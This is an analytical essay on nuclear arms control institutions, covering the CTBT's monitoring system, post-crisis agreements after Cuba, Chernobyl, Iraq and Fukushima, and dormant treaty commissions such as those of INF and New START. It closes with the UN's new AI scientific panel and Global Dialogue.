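A full ban was also not achievable in 1963, because the two sides disagreed about inspections and Kennedy would have struggled to win the two-thirds majority he needed in the Senate. The partial ban may have delayed a full one by some years, but I doubt it accounts for most of the 33-year gap. It also did little to bring about the full ban. It gave supporters a promise they could quote and an amendment clause that three governments could veto, but the technical preparation and the political opportunity came from elsewhere.

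### A monitoring system without a treaty in force

The CTBT can take effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. The negotiators chose countries that had nuclear reactors and took part in the disarmament conference. Britain, China and Russia wanted a rule that would include India, Israel and Pakistan, the three nuclear-armed states outside the NPT at the time. India had already said it would not sign, so the rule let one known opponent keep the treaty from taking effect.

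Nine of the 44 required ratifications are now missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

In 1996 the countries that signed the treaty created a preparatory commission in Vienna to build and run the monitoring system, without waiting for the treaty to take effect. They fund the commission together. One of its working groups handles administration, and another, open to technical experts from all the signatories, handles verification. A secretariat collects the data and sends analyses to governments, which judge for themselves whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test.

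According to Ringdal and colleagues, the commission had certified 303 of the planned 337 stations and laboratories by November 2021. The system detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, when the network was about 60 percent complete. It also supplied data on the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident, which gives governments another reason to keep paying for it.

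The commission cannot order on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force. This matters most for very small explosions, which distant sensors may miss or fail to identify. The United States has publicly questioned activities at Russian and Chinese test sites since 2019, but the three countries cannot use the treaty's inspections to settle the matter while they keep the treaty from entering into force.

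### Ratifications and testing policy in 2026

Tonga ratified the treaty in 2026, raising the number of ratifications to 179. Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, reports 188 signatures. Tonga's ratification does not bring the treaty closer to taking effect, because Tonga is not among the 44 states whose ratification is required.

The informal restraint on testing has weakened. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both denied, and said he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis". His energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that Russia's Sergei Ryabkov said his country would resume testing only if the United States did first.

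Robert Floyd, who heads the monitoring organisation, told the UN General Assembly at the end of August 2026 that there had been fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). North Korea carried out six of them, and India and Pakistan carried out the rest. The nuclear powers' pause in testing has therefore lasted much longer than the pauses of the Cold War, even though any of them could resume underground tests without breaking a treaty in force.

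Floyd has suggested that the United States, Russia and China ratify together, so that none of them has to go first and bind itself while its rivals stay free to test. Any one of six other countries, including India and North Korea, could still keep the treaty from taking effect.

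## Do shocks or routine reviews drive deeper agreements?

Governments negotiated over nuclear testing for decades, but they often moved fastest after unscheduled events, such as the Cuban missile crisis. One explanation of why agreements deepen is that a shock makes governments accept what they had previously refused. Another is that regular meetings build trust and let delegates accumulate drafts and technical knowledge, until a stricter text is only a small step away. A more sceptical explanation is that governments deepen an agreement only when their interests change, and the institution only records this change.

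These explanations predict different things. If shocks matter most, new obligations should follow soon after crises, on terms that the same governments had recently turned down. If routine reviews matter most, obligations should grow even without a crisis. If the interests of the most powerful governments matter most, neither a crisis nor a good draft will produce new obligations unless those governments want them. Many people combine the first two explanations, holding that shocks create the political will for an agreement whose text standing bodies provide.

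### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

During the crisis of October 1962, diplomatic messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev announced his final concession over the radio. Less than eight months later, on 20 June 1963, the two countries' delegates in Geneva signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between their governments. The link ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup. Each government had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader.

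Drafts of a possible hotline had existed since 1954, years before the crisis, according to PNND, a network of legislators who work on nuclear disarmament. Delegates could negotiate it in the ENDC, the Geneva disarmament committee, which had been meeting since early 1962. The negotiators of the August 1963 partial test ban also worked from an earlier draft, which the United States and Britain had presented two months before the crisis.

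The crisis therefore led governments to take up proposals they already had, but not ones that required major concessions. The hotline limited no weapons, and the United States wanted to reserve it for emergencies that moved too fast for normal consultation, according to a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped for wider agreements.

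Later improvements to the hotline came from ordinary negotiation. According to FAS, a working group of the SALT delegations agreed in 1971 to add two satellite circuits, which came into use in 1978, and a 1984 agreement added fax machines. These changes made the link faster and more reliable but did not extend it to anything else.

### Chernobyl and the two accident conventions

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident, while fallout spread across Europe. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to convene experts to draft two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries they affect. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 states met in Vienna from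 21 July to 15 August and agreed on both texts by consensus. The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the accident.

The notification convention requires a government to tell other countries "forthwith" about an accident that could send significant radiation across its borders. The government must report the accident's time, place and nature, then supply data on the release. The convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect, so it was in force by 27 October.

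The experts could work this quickly because others had already done much of the drafting. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* lists an IAEA assistance plan of 1959, an agreement among the Nordic countries in 1963 and model agreements the agency circulated in 1967. Most of what the experts needed came later, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979. That accident released little radiation and did not contaminate other countries. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed preparing a convention. IAEA members thought this would take too long and that they should develop voluntary guidelines first. The agency published guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985.

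The Soviet Union helped write the reporting guidelines that became the basis of the 1986 notification convention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). When asked what difference a convention would have made in April, IAEA director general Hans Blix replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation."

The two accidents are useful to compare because governments responded to both in the same forum and discussed nearly the same subject. In the early 1980s they considered a binding agreement but chose guidelines, whereas a few weeks after Chernobyl they ordered that a binding agreement be drafted. This is good evidence that the shock changed what they would accept, although Soviet policy was already changing for other reasons. At the Stockholm conference in August 1986, for instance, Moscow accepted military inspections.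 The Soviets might have agreed to report accidents even without Chernobyl, but probably not as early as that summer.

The shock also had limited effects. Several governments wanted the convention to cover accidents with nuclear weapons, and the Netherlands asked countries to report any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant. The conference referred these proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. The five nuclear-weapon states promised to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect their neighbours, but the convention did not require them to. It's unclear whether the new duty would have produced an earlier warning in April 1986, because the head of the Soviet delegation said officials had not at first understood how serious the accident was.

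Rules on preventing accidents took much longer. People had suggested a convention on reactor safety since the 1960s, but governments preferred voluntary standards. They began planning one only after an IAEA conference in September 1991, and adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. By then the Soviet bloc had collapsed and Western governments were worried about its ageing reactors, so Chernobyl was not the only cause.

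The 1994 convention covers only civil nuclear power plants on land, although some governments had wanted it to include the whole nuclear fuel cycle. It contains no penalties. Each party writes a report on its own safety measures, which the other parties question at a meeting every three years.

### Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave IAEA inspectors sweeping powers in Iraq. They discovered a large nuclear weapons programme in a country that belonged to the NPT and that the agency had inspected for years. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes how Iraq had exploited the rules. Inspectors had visited three declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists separated plutonium and tested enrichment equipment in other buildings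 on the site. The standard NPT safeguards agreement gave inspectors routine access only to certain points within declared facilities. Iraq had also produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate that it did not have to declare.

The IAEA's board used its existing powers first. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* reports that decisions in 1992 reaffirmed the original intent of INFCIRC 153, the standard agreement, on undeclared material. The board also asked governments to provide designs for a new nuclear plant once they decided to build it. Iraq had not been firmly obliged to tell the agency about a plant until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it.

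Broader access needed new legal authority, and the IAEA had no draft ready. In 1993 its secretariat began a study, named Programme 93+2 because it was supposed to take two years. The staff carried out field trials and legal analysis, and the board discussed the subject at almost every meeting. Events in North Korea kept up the pressure. In 1992 and 1993, inspectors' samples did not match the government's account of its plutonium production, and it refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites.

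According to the IAEA, the secretariat revised its early drafts after comments from governments and presented a formal draft in June 1996. A committee of member states negotiated the text from July 1996 to April 1997, and the board approved it as the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010) attributes the speed of these final talks to the secretariat's nearly complete draft.

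A country that accepts the protocol must declare much more about its nuclear industry. Inspectors can enter every building at a nuclear site and can ask for access elsewhere to resolve a question. To protect their industries, governments weakened some of the original proposals. They agreed to report exports of specialised nuclear equipment but not imports, and left out equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses.

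Rosenthal and colleagues credit American leadership and the secretariat's technical work, among other things. They also mention that Iraq, having lost a war, could not influence the IAEA's deliberations. But in most consensus forums, the government whose conduct caused alarm is present and can obstruct the response, as Iran did at the 2026 NPT conference.

The Additional Protocol is also voluntary. By December 2021, 138 states had one in force, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. But Iran, Egypt and Brazil were among the states without one in 2009, when Rosenthal and colleagues compiled their list. The discovery in Iraq therefore led most countries to accept closer inspection, but did not force the countries that caused most concern to do so.

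### Why Fukushima changed so little treaty law

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. More than 160,000 people fled nearby towns. Governments were far better equipped to respond than they had been after Chernobyl in 1986, with a safety convention, regular review meetings, an amendment procedure and the IAEA's permanent staff.

States first responded to the 2011 Fukushima accident with non-binding measures. In September 2011 IAEA members endorsed an action plan on nuclear safety, and most countries with nuclear plants reassessed whether those plants could withstand extreme events. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety held a special meeting in 2012 and revised the guidance for their reviews.

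In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a binding amendment. It would have required new plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one occurred, to avoid releases that contaminated land for years. The amendment also said that these objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants", as quoted in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). This was the expensive part, because owners might have had to rebuild old reactors or close them.

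Two thirds of the parties voting at the 2014 review meeting agreed to hold a conference on the amendment, and a working group met eight times to prepare for it. In a report carried by Swissinfo, eight diplomats said that the United States and Russia were trying to derail the proposal. The United States generated the most nuclear power of any country, and Russia exported the most reactors. A European diplomat quoted in elEconomista's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* said the opponents were concerned about national sovereignty. The opponents also argued that ratification would drag on in national parliaments, according to The Japan Times (2015).

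The conference could have adopted the amendment by a two-thirds majority, but the parties chose to proceed by consensus. Their chairman, Rafael Grossi of Argentina, warned that a regime with two sets of standards would be "a clear loss". On 9 February 2015 they adopted the Vienna Declaration, a political commitment. It keeps the Swiss objective for new plants, but calls only for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements to existing ones. The parties also agreed to report on these principles at future review meetings.

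Cost seems a better explanation for the failure than Switzerland's timing. Switzerland made its proposal 33 months after Fukushima, while the IAEA had ordered its two conventions less than four weeks after Chernobyl. But the parties had also chosen voluntary measures in 2011 and 2012, when the accident was recent. The European Union's experience supports the cost explanation. In July 2014 it amended its binding directive on nuclear safety to include a similar objective, again limiting improvements at existing plants to what was reasonably practicable. Governments with similar regulations could make a softer version of the rule into law.

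### Can governments start shallow and deepen later?

The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed a common strategy of attracting as many countries as possible with light obligations, deciding by consensus, and hoping that regular meetings would persuade them to accept more. *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (Downs, Danish and Barsoom, 2000) examined this strategy. "Transformational" refers to the hope that taking part will transform what governments want.

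They studied multilateral environmental agreements, again using depth to mean departure from what states would have done anyway. They found little support for the claim that agreements that start broad and shallow later deepen more than others. A likely reason is that starting this way admits reluctant governments and then gives each of them a veto.

The alternative is to begin with the governments willing to do the most and admit others on the same terms. Suppose five countries each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant and would accept cuts of at most 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent respectively. If all five must agree on one figure, each will cut 10 percent, for a total of 50 tonnes. The three most willing could instead agree on 30 percent, for a total of 90 tonnes.

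The advantage disappears if the reluctant countries are much larger. If the two least willing countries emit 1,000 tonnes each, a 10 percent cut by all five removes 230 tonnes, while the smaller group still removes only 90. Nuclear arms control resembles this second example because the United States and Russia own most of the weapons, so even a strict agreement without them may leave most of the problem untouched.

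There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. Environmental agreements seldom involve the fear of a sudden military disadvantage, and any estimate of depth is crude. Disagreement among governments could explain both the shallow design and the lack of growth. Some of the agreements were also young in 2000, such as the 1992 climate convention.

The Montreal Protocol grew out of a 1985 framework convention with few firm duties, and its members later tightened its limits repeatedly. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol at first, but it restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and its fund helped bring in poorer ones. Its success does not contradict the finding, because it does not show that meetings alone would have been enough.

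Chayes and Chayes have more faith in meetings, but mainly as a way to improve compliance. They argue that most governments keep their agreements because they negotiated terms that suited them and because reconsidering every obligation takes effort. Sanctions are expensive to organise and governments rarely use them, so Chayes and Chayes prefer to make conduct visible, settle unclear wording and help countries that lack money or expertise. A government that depends on others' cooperation will also find it uncomfortable to keep explaining why it has not done what it promised.

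Nuclear safety reviews offer some evidence for this. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA report that several countries improved their handling of spent fuel or radioactive waste before the first review meeting of a related 1997 convention. Many governments also voluntarily began to publish their safety reports and their answers to other countries' questions. This evidence comes from IAEA officials and the governments under review, so it may be too favourable, but it concerns specific changes made because a meeting was approaching.

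North Korea shows the limits of consultation. Its government was hiding past plutonium production, so clearer wording or technical help would not have solved the problem. Enforcement may matter even for treaties without formal penalties, although Downs observed in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that the growth of cooperation had led many scholars to question its value. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai cites Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who found that fear of retaliation helped secure compliance with some US-Soviet arms agreements. The SCC's private talks may therefore have worked partly because each side could respond to serious cheating by building more weapons.

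Even if Chayes and Chayes are right about compliance, that does not tell us much about whether agreements deepen. A government may submit an overdue report because other delegates ask about it, but still refuse a new limit. This is roughly what happened with nuclear safety, where reviews made governments more open but did not persuade them to adopt the Swiss amendment.

### Do shocks supply the will and standing bodies the text?

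The table compares what governments had ready before each shock with what they agreed afterwards.

| Shock | Already available | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline proposals, a draft partial test ban and the Geneva committee | Hotline and Limited Test Ban Treaty | Eight to nine months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Model agreements on assistance | Voluntary guidelines | Five to six years |
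| Chernobyl, 1986 | Guidelines on reporting and assistance | Two accident conventions | Five months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Voluntary safety standards | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Eight years |
| Iraq's programme, 1991 | Inspectors and a standard agreement, but no draft on wider access | Model Additional Protocol | Six years |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Safety convention with reviews and an amendment procedure | Political declaration | Four years |

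Governments moved fastest when they had a usable text, which fits the combined explanation. But the quick agreements also required less of them. Installing a teleprinter or promising to report an accident is easier than opening buildings to inspectors. Officials may also prepare drafts on subjects where they expect agreement, so a draft could be a sign that the subject was easy as well as a reason governments agreed quickly.

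The Chernobyl comparison partly avoids this problem because governments had considered a similar obligation before the accident and declined to make it binding. In Iraq's case, the secretariat's five years of preparation probably shortened the final negotiation, but the discovery had lost some of its urgency by then.

Standing bodies only sometimes supply the text. In 1963 governments wrote the drafts, and the Geneva committee provided a place to discuss them. After Chernobyl and the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA's permanent staff did much of the work. The SCC had no independent staff, so it could not have prepared a text that neither government had asked for. A commission that only brings delegations together may therefore be less useful after a shock than one whose staff can write and test proposals beforehand.

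Shocks are not always necessary either. The Montreal Protocol's limits grew stricter without a sudden crisis, and the Soviets accepted inspections in Stockholm mainly because their policy had changed. Shocks can also make agreement harder, as the invasions of Afghanistan and Ukraine did for US-Russian arms control.

The sceptical explanation best explains how far the agreements went. The nuclear powers kept weapons accidents out of the 1986 convention, and the United States and Russia resisted a costly duty to upgrade old reactors. China and Russia accepted only the parts of the Additional Protocol that concerned their dealings with countries without nuclear weapons. But it explains the timing less well. Governments wanted warning of foreign nuclear accidents before 1986, and it took Chernobyl to make them accept a duty to give it.

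A fair test of the combined claim would list shocks, including those that produced no agreement, and record which drafts and forums existed the day before each one. The claim would be weaker if governments without a draft or a forum reached equally demanding agreements just as quickly, if negotiators regularly discarded the prepared texts and started again, or if new obligations were no more common after shocks than in quiet years. The last comparison needs a short time limit after each shock, since some crisis will have occurred in the six years before almost any treaty.

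Soviet archives could provide another test. If they showed that Moscow had decided before April 1986 to make the reporting guidelines binding, Chernobyl would be a much weaker explanation for the notification convention.

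## Do treaty bodies stop working before treaties end?

A standing body can help after a shock only if its members still attend. The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission did not meet for 13 years, and New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission last met more than four years before its treaty expired. But two commissions in Vienna, for the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Open Skies treaties, kept meeting after a major power stopped taking part.

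| Body | Last regular meeting | Last agreed decision | American accusation | Suspension or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) | 2003, then single sessions in 2016 and 2017 | None from the 2016 and 2017 sessions | July 2014, over a Russian missile | US withdrawal, August 2019 |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission (New START) | October 2021 | April 2019, the latest published | January 2023, over inspections and meetings | Russian suspension, February 2023 |
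| Joint Consultative Group (conventional forces) | Russia stopped attending in March 2015 | 1999, the last major text, never in force | 1991, over Soviet equipment | Russian suspension, December 2007, and withdrawal, November 2023 |
| Open Skies Consultative Commission | Continued after both withdrawals | Yearly flight quotas | 2017, over limits on flights | US withdrawal, November 2020, and Russian withdrawal, December 2021 |

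### The INF commission and the Russian missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Article XIII required the two governments to meet in the Special Verification Commission if either asked, to resolve compliance questions and agree on ways to make the treaty work better. They took turns presiding and met in private. However, the treaty did not specify what should happen at a meeting, as Houghton (2016) points out in *Dispute Resolution Over Alleged Russian Breaches of the INF Treaty*.

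The commission was busy at first. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it opened on 6 June 1988, five days after the treaty took effect. Inspectors carried out more than 200 inspections that year under provisional rules while the delegates negotiated permanent ones. The resulting memorandum of December 1989 had six annexes on matters such as equipment, transport and inspectors' meals. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and neither government called a meeting after 2003. Houghton suggests that the end of inspections may explain this.

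American intelligence began detecting suspicious Russian cruise missile tests as early as 2008. The US government publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014, but President Obama raised the matter directly with Putin instead of convening the commission. RFE/RL's *U.S. Calls For Meeting With Russia Over Missile Treaty Dispute* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US arms control negotiator, thought a session would not be helpful. The commission had become so obscure that *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016), on the specialist blog Arms Control Law, admits its writer had not known about it.

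The United States finally asked for a meeting in October 2016. By then, according to the Arms Control Association's *Next Steps on U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute*, American officials feared that Russia was making more missiles than it needed for testing. Two Republican committee chairmen had also written to Obama that month, complaining that his administration had failed to confront Russia.

The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November 2016, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine taking part, according to the U.S. State Department's *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016). Russia had its own complaints about American armed drones, the target missiles used in missile-defence tests, and a launcher in Europe that it said could fire cruise missiles. The Congressional Research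 Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) reports that the United States and Russia made no progress. By February 2017 the press was reporting that Russia had begun to deploy the missile the United States had complained about.

Another session in December 2017 did not settle the dispute either. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. Russia later offered ways to check the missile, but Andrea Thompson, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, considered them inadequate, according to Defense Daily. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

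Russia had met its duty to attend, but that duty required little, since Russia could deny the charge, make its own accusations and leave. With no inspections since 2001, the commission also had no agreed way to establish how far the missile could fly.

### New START's commission before the war in Ukraine

New START's negotiators modelled the Bilateral Consultative Commission on START's commission and also drew on the INF Treaty's. According to *New START ABA*, the American government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, the commission had to meet whenever either side asked, and at least twice a year unless both agreed otherwise. Either side could put any question within the commission's remit on the agenda.

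The commission could resolve compliance questions and change technical parts of the treaty's protocol, but it could not alter substantive rights or obligations. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010) notes that delegates could negotiate amendments there, though these would still need the Senate's approval.

Much of the Bilateral Consultative Commission's work was extremely detailed. It produced eight numbered agreements. *Agreement Number 1* (2012) covered demonstrations of equipment for playing back missile test data, and one from October 2017 covered reporting dates. The fifth required American crews to show Russian inspectors that a cover on a Trident missile sat within three centimetres of its position in an earlier demonstration. The commissioners signed that agreement on 28 February 2014, while Russian forces were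 seizing Crimea.

They also decided each year for how many missile launches the two countries would exchange telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight. The published texts of the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* run from 2012 to April 2019, and the number was always one launch per country. The last came two months after the United States gave formal notice that it was leaving the INF Treaty.

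### From the pandemic to suspension

In March 2020 the two governments paused inspections because of COVID-19. The commission did not meet again until 5 October 2021, when it opened a ten-day session in Geneva, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups*. That session was its last. The US Defense Department had expected inspections to restart on 1 November 2021, but they apparently did not.

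On 8 August 2022, after the United States announced it wanted to inspect a site, Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection. It argued that American sanctions and visa rules prevented its own inspectors from travelling. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions, but the US government said these were for particular problems at particular sites.

The commission was the obvious place to settle this, and the two sides scheduled a session in Cairo from 29 November to 6 December, but they wanted different agendas. Lee (2022) reports in *U.S. says Russia abruptly postponed resumption of arms control talks* that the State Department's spokesman said the talks would deal entirely with inspections and leave out Ukraine. TASS reported that Russia also wanted to discuss American launchers and bombers that the United States said it had converted to non-nuclear use.

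Russia called off the session the day before it was due to open. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, complained that the Americans wanted to push for inspections rather than address Russian concerns. He also cited Ukraine and said "the decision was made at the political level", according to DW's *Russia snubs US, boycotts key nuclear negotiations* (2022). He called the cancellation a postponement, but Russia never agreed to a new date.

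The protocol required a session within 45 days of the proposed start, in this case by 13 January 2023. On 31 January the United States accused Russia for the first time of failing to comply with New START, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). The United States cited both the missed session and the refusal of inspections. An American official said Russia could easily remedy both.

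Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. No commission could have met his conditions for returning, which were that Washington stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks (Bugos 2023, *Russia Suspends New START*).

The United States could still object, and in March it called the suspension legally invalid and proposed an emergency session of the commission. Russia promptly refused, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). The United States then withheld its twice-yearly data and, from June, routine notifications about its missiles and launchers. Officials called these steps countermeasures, which international law allows a state to take to induce another to keep its obligations. Russia did not return, and the commission held no session in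 2023 or 2024.

### The two commissions in Vienna

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters from the Atlantic to the Urals. Its Joint Consultative Group considered compliance questions and unclear wording. The group decided by consensus, but the treaty had many members, so one absent government could not stop the others from meeting.

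The treaty faced a serious dispute before it took effect. The Soviet Union had moved large quantities of equipment east of the Urals and claimed that some of its ground units were naval forces, which the limits did not cover. The United States held up ratification, and in June 1991 the Soviets made pledges in Vienna that settled the matter. They made this concession in multilateral talks, but the delay in ratification gave them a reason to make it.

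In 1999 the parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe signed an adapted version. NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the original treaty in December 2007 and stopped providing data and accepting inspections, but it kept attending the Joint Consultative Group for more than seven years. NATO members did not stop carrying out their own obligations towards Russia until November 2011. In March 2015 Russia stopped attending the group and asked Belarus to represent its interests there. Russia left the treaty in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended their participation.

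The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let members make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. Its commission allocated the flights and dealt with disputes about routes and sensors, also by consensus. According to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, this treaty and the one on conventional forces both allowed technical changes much like those New START's commission could make.

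A dispute between Russia and Georgia kept the Open Skies commission from agreeing on quotas for 2018, so there were almost no flights that year, though they resumed in 2019. Meanwhile, the United States accused Russia of illegally restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and restricted some Russian flights over American territory in return. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia left in December 2021. The commission kept meeting, and the remaining members kept the treaty in force.

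### Does silence cause a treaty to collapse?

A long gap between meetings could plausibly do damage, because officials lose their experience and contacts, and small complaints grow into large ones. The INF case offers some support. A government can abandon a missile more easily during testing than after production has started, but the commission did not meet until eight years after the first suspicious tests.

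However, the governments had other ways to talk. American officials had raised the missile with Moscow at the highest level, and Russia denied the charge there too. An earlier session might have given any Russian opponents of the missile an argument against it, but there is no evidence that it would have stopped the programme.

Other treaties have survived long gaps in their commissions' work. The United States and Russia extended New START in February 2021, although its commission had not met since before the pandemic. The commission for civil nuclear explosions never had one to examine, so its inactivity did no harm. The SCC signed no agreements in Reagan's first term, but the ABM Treaty lasted another 17 years after that.

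Active commissions have also failed to save treaties. The SCC produced a package of agreements in 1997, less than five years before the ABM Treaty ended, and the Open Skies commission was still meeting when the United States and Russia left.

A missed meeting can do direct but more limited damage. New START required the commission to decide each year how many launches the telemetry exchange would cover, so when the commission did not meet in 2024, there was no exchange. A rule carrying over the previous year's number by default would have helped during an innocent interruption such as the pandemic, but Russia would probably have ignored it after 2023, as it ignored the rules on inspections and data.

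### Is it a symptom of a wider break?

This explanation fits the Cairo session well. Russia's stated reasons included the war, and its conditions for returning to the treaty had little to do with how the treaty was working. In early 2024, Russia also rejected an American proposal for new nuclear arms talks.

Bad relations explain the INF commission's inactivity much less well. The inactivity began after 2003, when relations were fairly good, because the delegates had little left to do. Bad relations also did not stop New START's commission from working. From 2014 to 2019, the two governments quarrelled over Crimea and accused each other of breaking the INF Treaty, but they kept signing technical agreements under New START.

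The amount of shared work may explain this contrast. Both sides carried out inspections under New START, so each government needed the commission to maintain its own inspectors' access. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) reports a total of 328 inspections and 19 commission meetings by February 2023. But all the inspections took place before the pandemic pause. By the time of the Cairo dispute, the two governments had gone more than two and a half years without inspections, which had given the commission most of its work. The pause may have made it easier for Russia to stay away, though the war was probably the main cause.

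### How useful is dormancy as a warning?

When a treaty's commission stops meeting, that by itself is a poor sign that the treaty will soon collapse. The INF Treaty lasted nearly 16 years after its commission stopped meeting in 2003. New START's commission stopped meeting in 2020, and the parties extended the treaty within a year.

An unexplained refusal to meet is more informative than silence. Russia withdrew from the Cairo session 85 days before Putin announced the suspension. Suppose that one treaty in ten breaks down over some period. If commissions fall silent in 60 percent of the treaties that break down and 30 percent of those that survive, silence raises the estimated chance of a breakdown from 10 to about 18 percent. If governments refuse a requested meeting in 40 percent of the treaties that break down but only 2 percent of those that survive, a refusal raises it to about 69 percent.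 These percentages are invented, and there are too few arms control commissions to estimate real ones, but they illustrate why an event that seldom happens in healthy treaties is a better signal than a common one.

Even a good signal may add little to what governments already know. Russia had blocked inspections in August 2022, more than three months before it called off the Cairo session. In the INF dispute, intelligence on the missile tests was far more informative than the lack of meetings. A warning system based on attendance can also miss a breakdown entirely. Russia was still sending delegates to Vienna years after it had stopped carrying out the conventional forces treaty.

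### A duty to meet without a penalty

Both bilateral treaties required the parties to meet on request. Neither set a penalty for refusing or authorized anyone else to decide the dispute in the meantime. A government could complain, take countermeasures or leave the treaty.

Tighter deadlines do not solve this. START had elaborate rules for urgent complaints, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. The accused government could offer a site visit or another way to resolve the concern. If the other side asked for more information, it had seven days to respond, and the request did not postpone the session. Such rules prevent delay when both governments want to settle the matter, but Russia let a New START deadline pass.

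A treaty could instead list in advance the benefits that a government would lose by refusing to meet. This would avoid some of the legal argument over countermeasures, but the penalty would work only if the government valued what it lost. The American countermeasures of 2023 probably did Russia little harm. After withholding its data update in March, the United States published the total numbers for its nuclear forces in May, in the interest of transparency. Withholding more would have hurt Russia more, but it would also have made the American arsenal less transparent while the United States was asking Russia for openness.

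Having many members partly protects a commission when one government stops attending. In Vienna, the remaining governments could continue without Russia or the United States, whereas a two-party commission stops as soon as one party stays away. But the remaining governments could not make the absent one return or accept an inspection.

Governments can also put the most important exchanges of information in a separate agreement, so that they can continue if the treaty's commission fails. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would continue to give notice of long-range missile launches. A separate 1988 US-Soviet agreement already required these notices, and they did not depend on the commission meeting. Both governments had a strong reason to continue them, since either could mistake an unannounced test for an attack.

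## Could the UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue grow into stronger institutions?

Each arms control commission served a treaty whose parties had accepted limits, but the UN's two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a yearly conference, serve no treaty. In the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement of September 2024, UN members promised to create both bodies. They settled the details in a General Assembly resolution eleven months later.

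### What resolution 79/325 set up

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. They can also write shorter thematic briefs and may update the Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution does not let them test a model, demand data from a company or visit a laboratory. Military AI is outside the remit of both the Panel and the Dialogue.

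The Secretary-General held an open call for members and recommended 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He had to balance regions and genders, and could pick no UN employees and no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people were candidates, according to the United Nations (2026).

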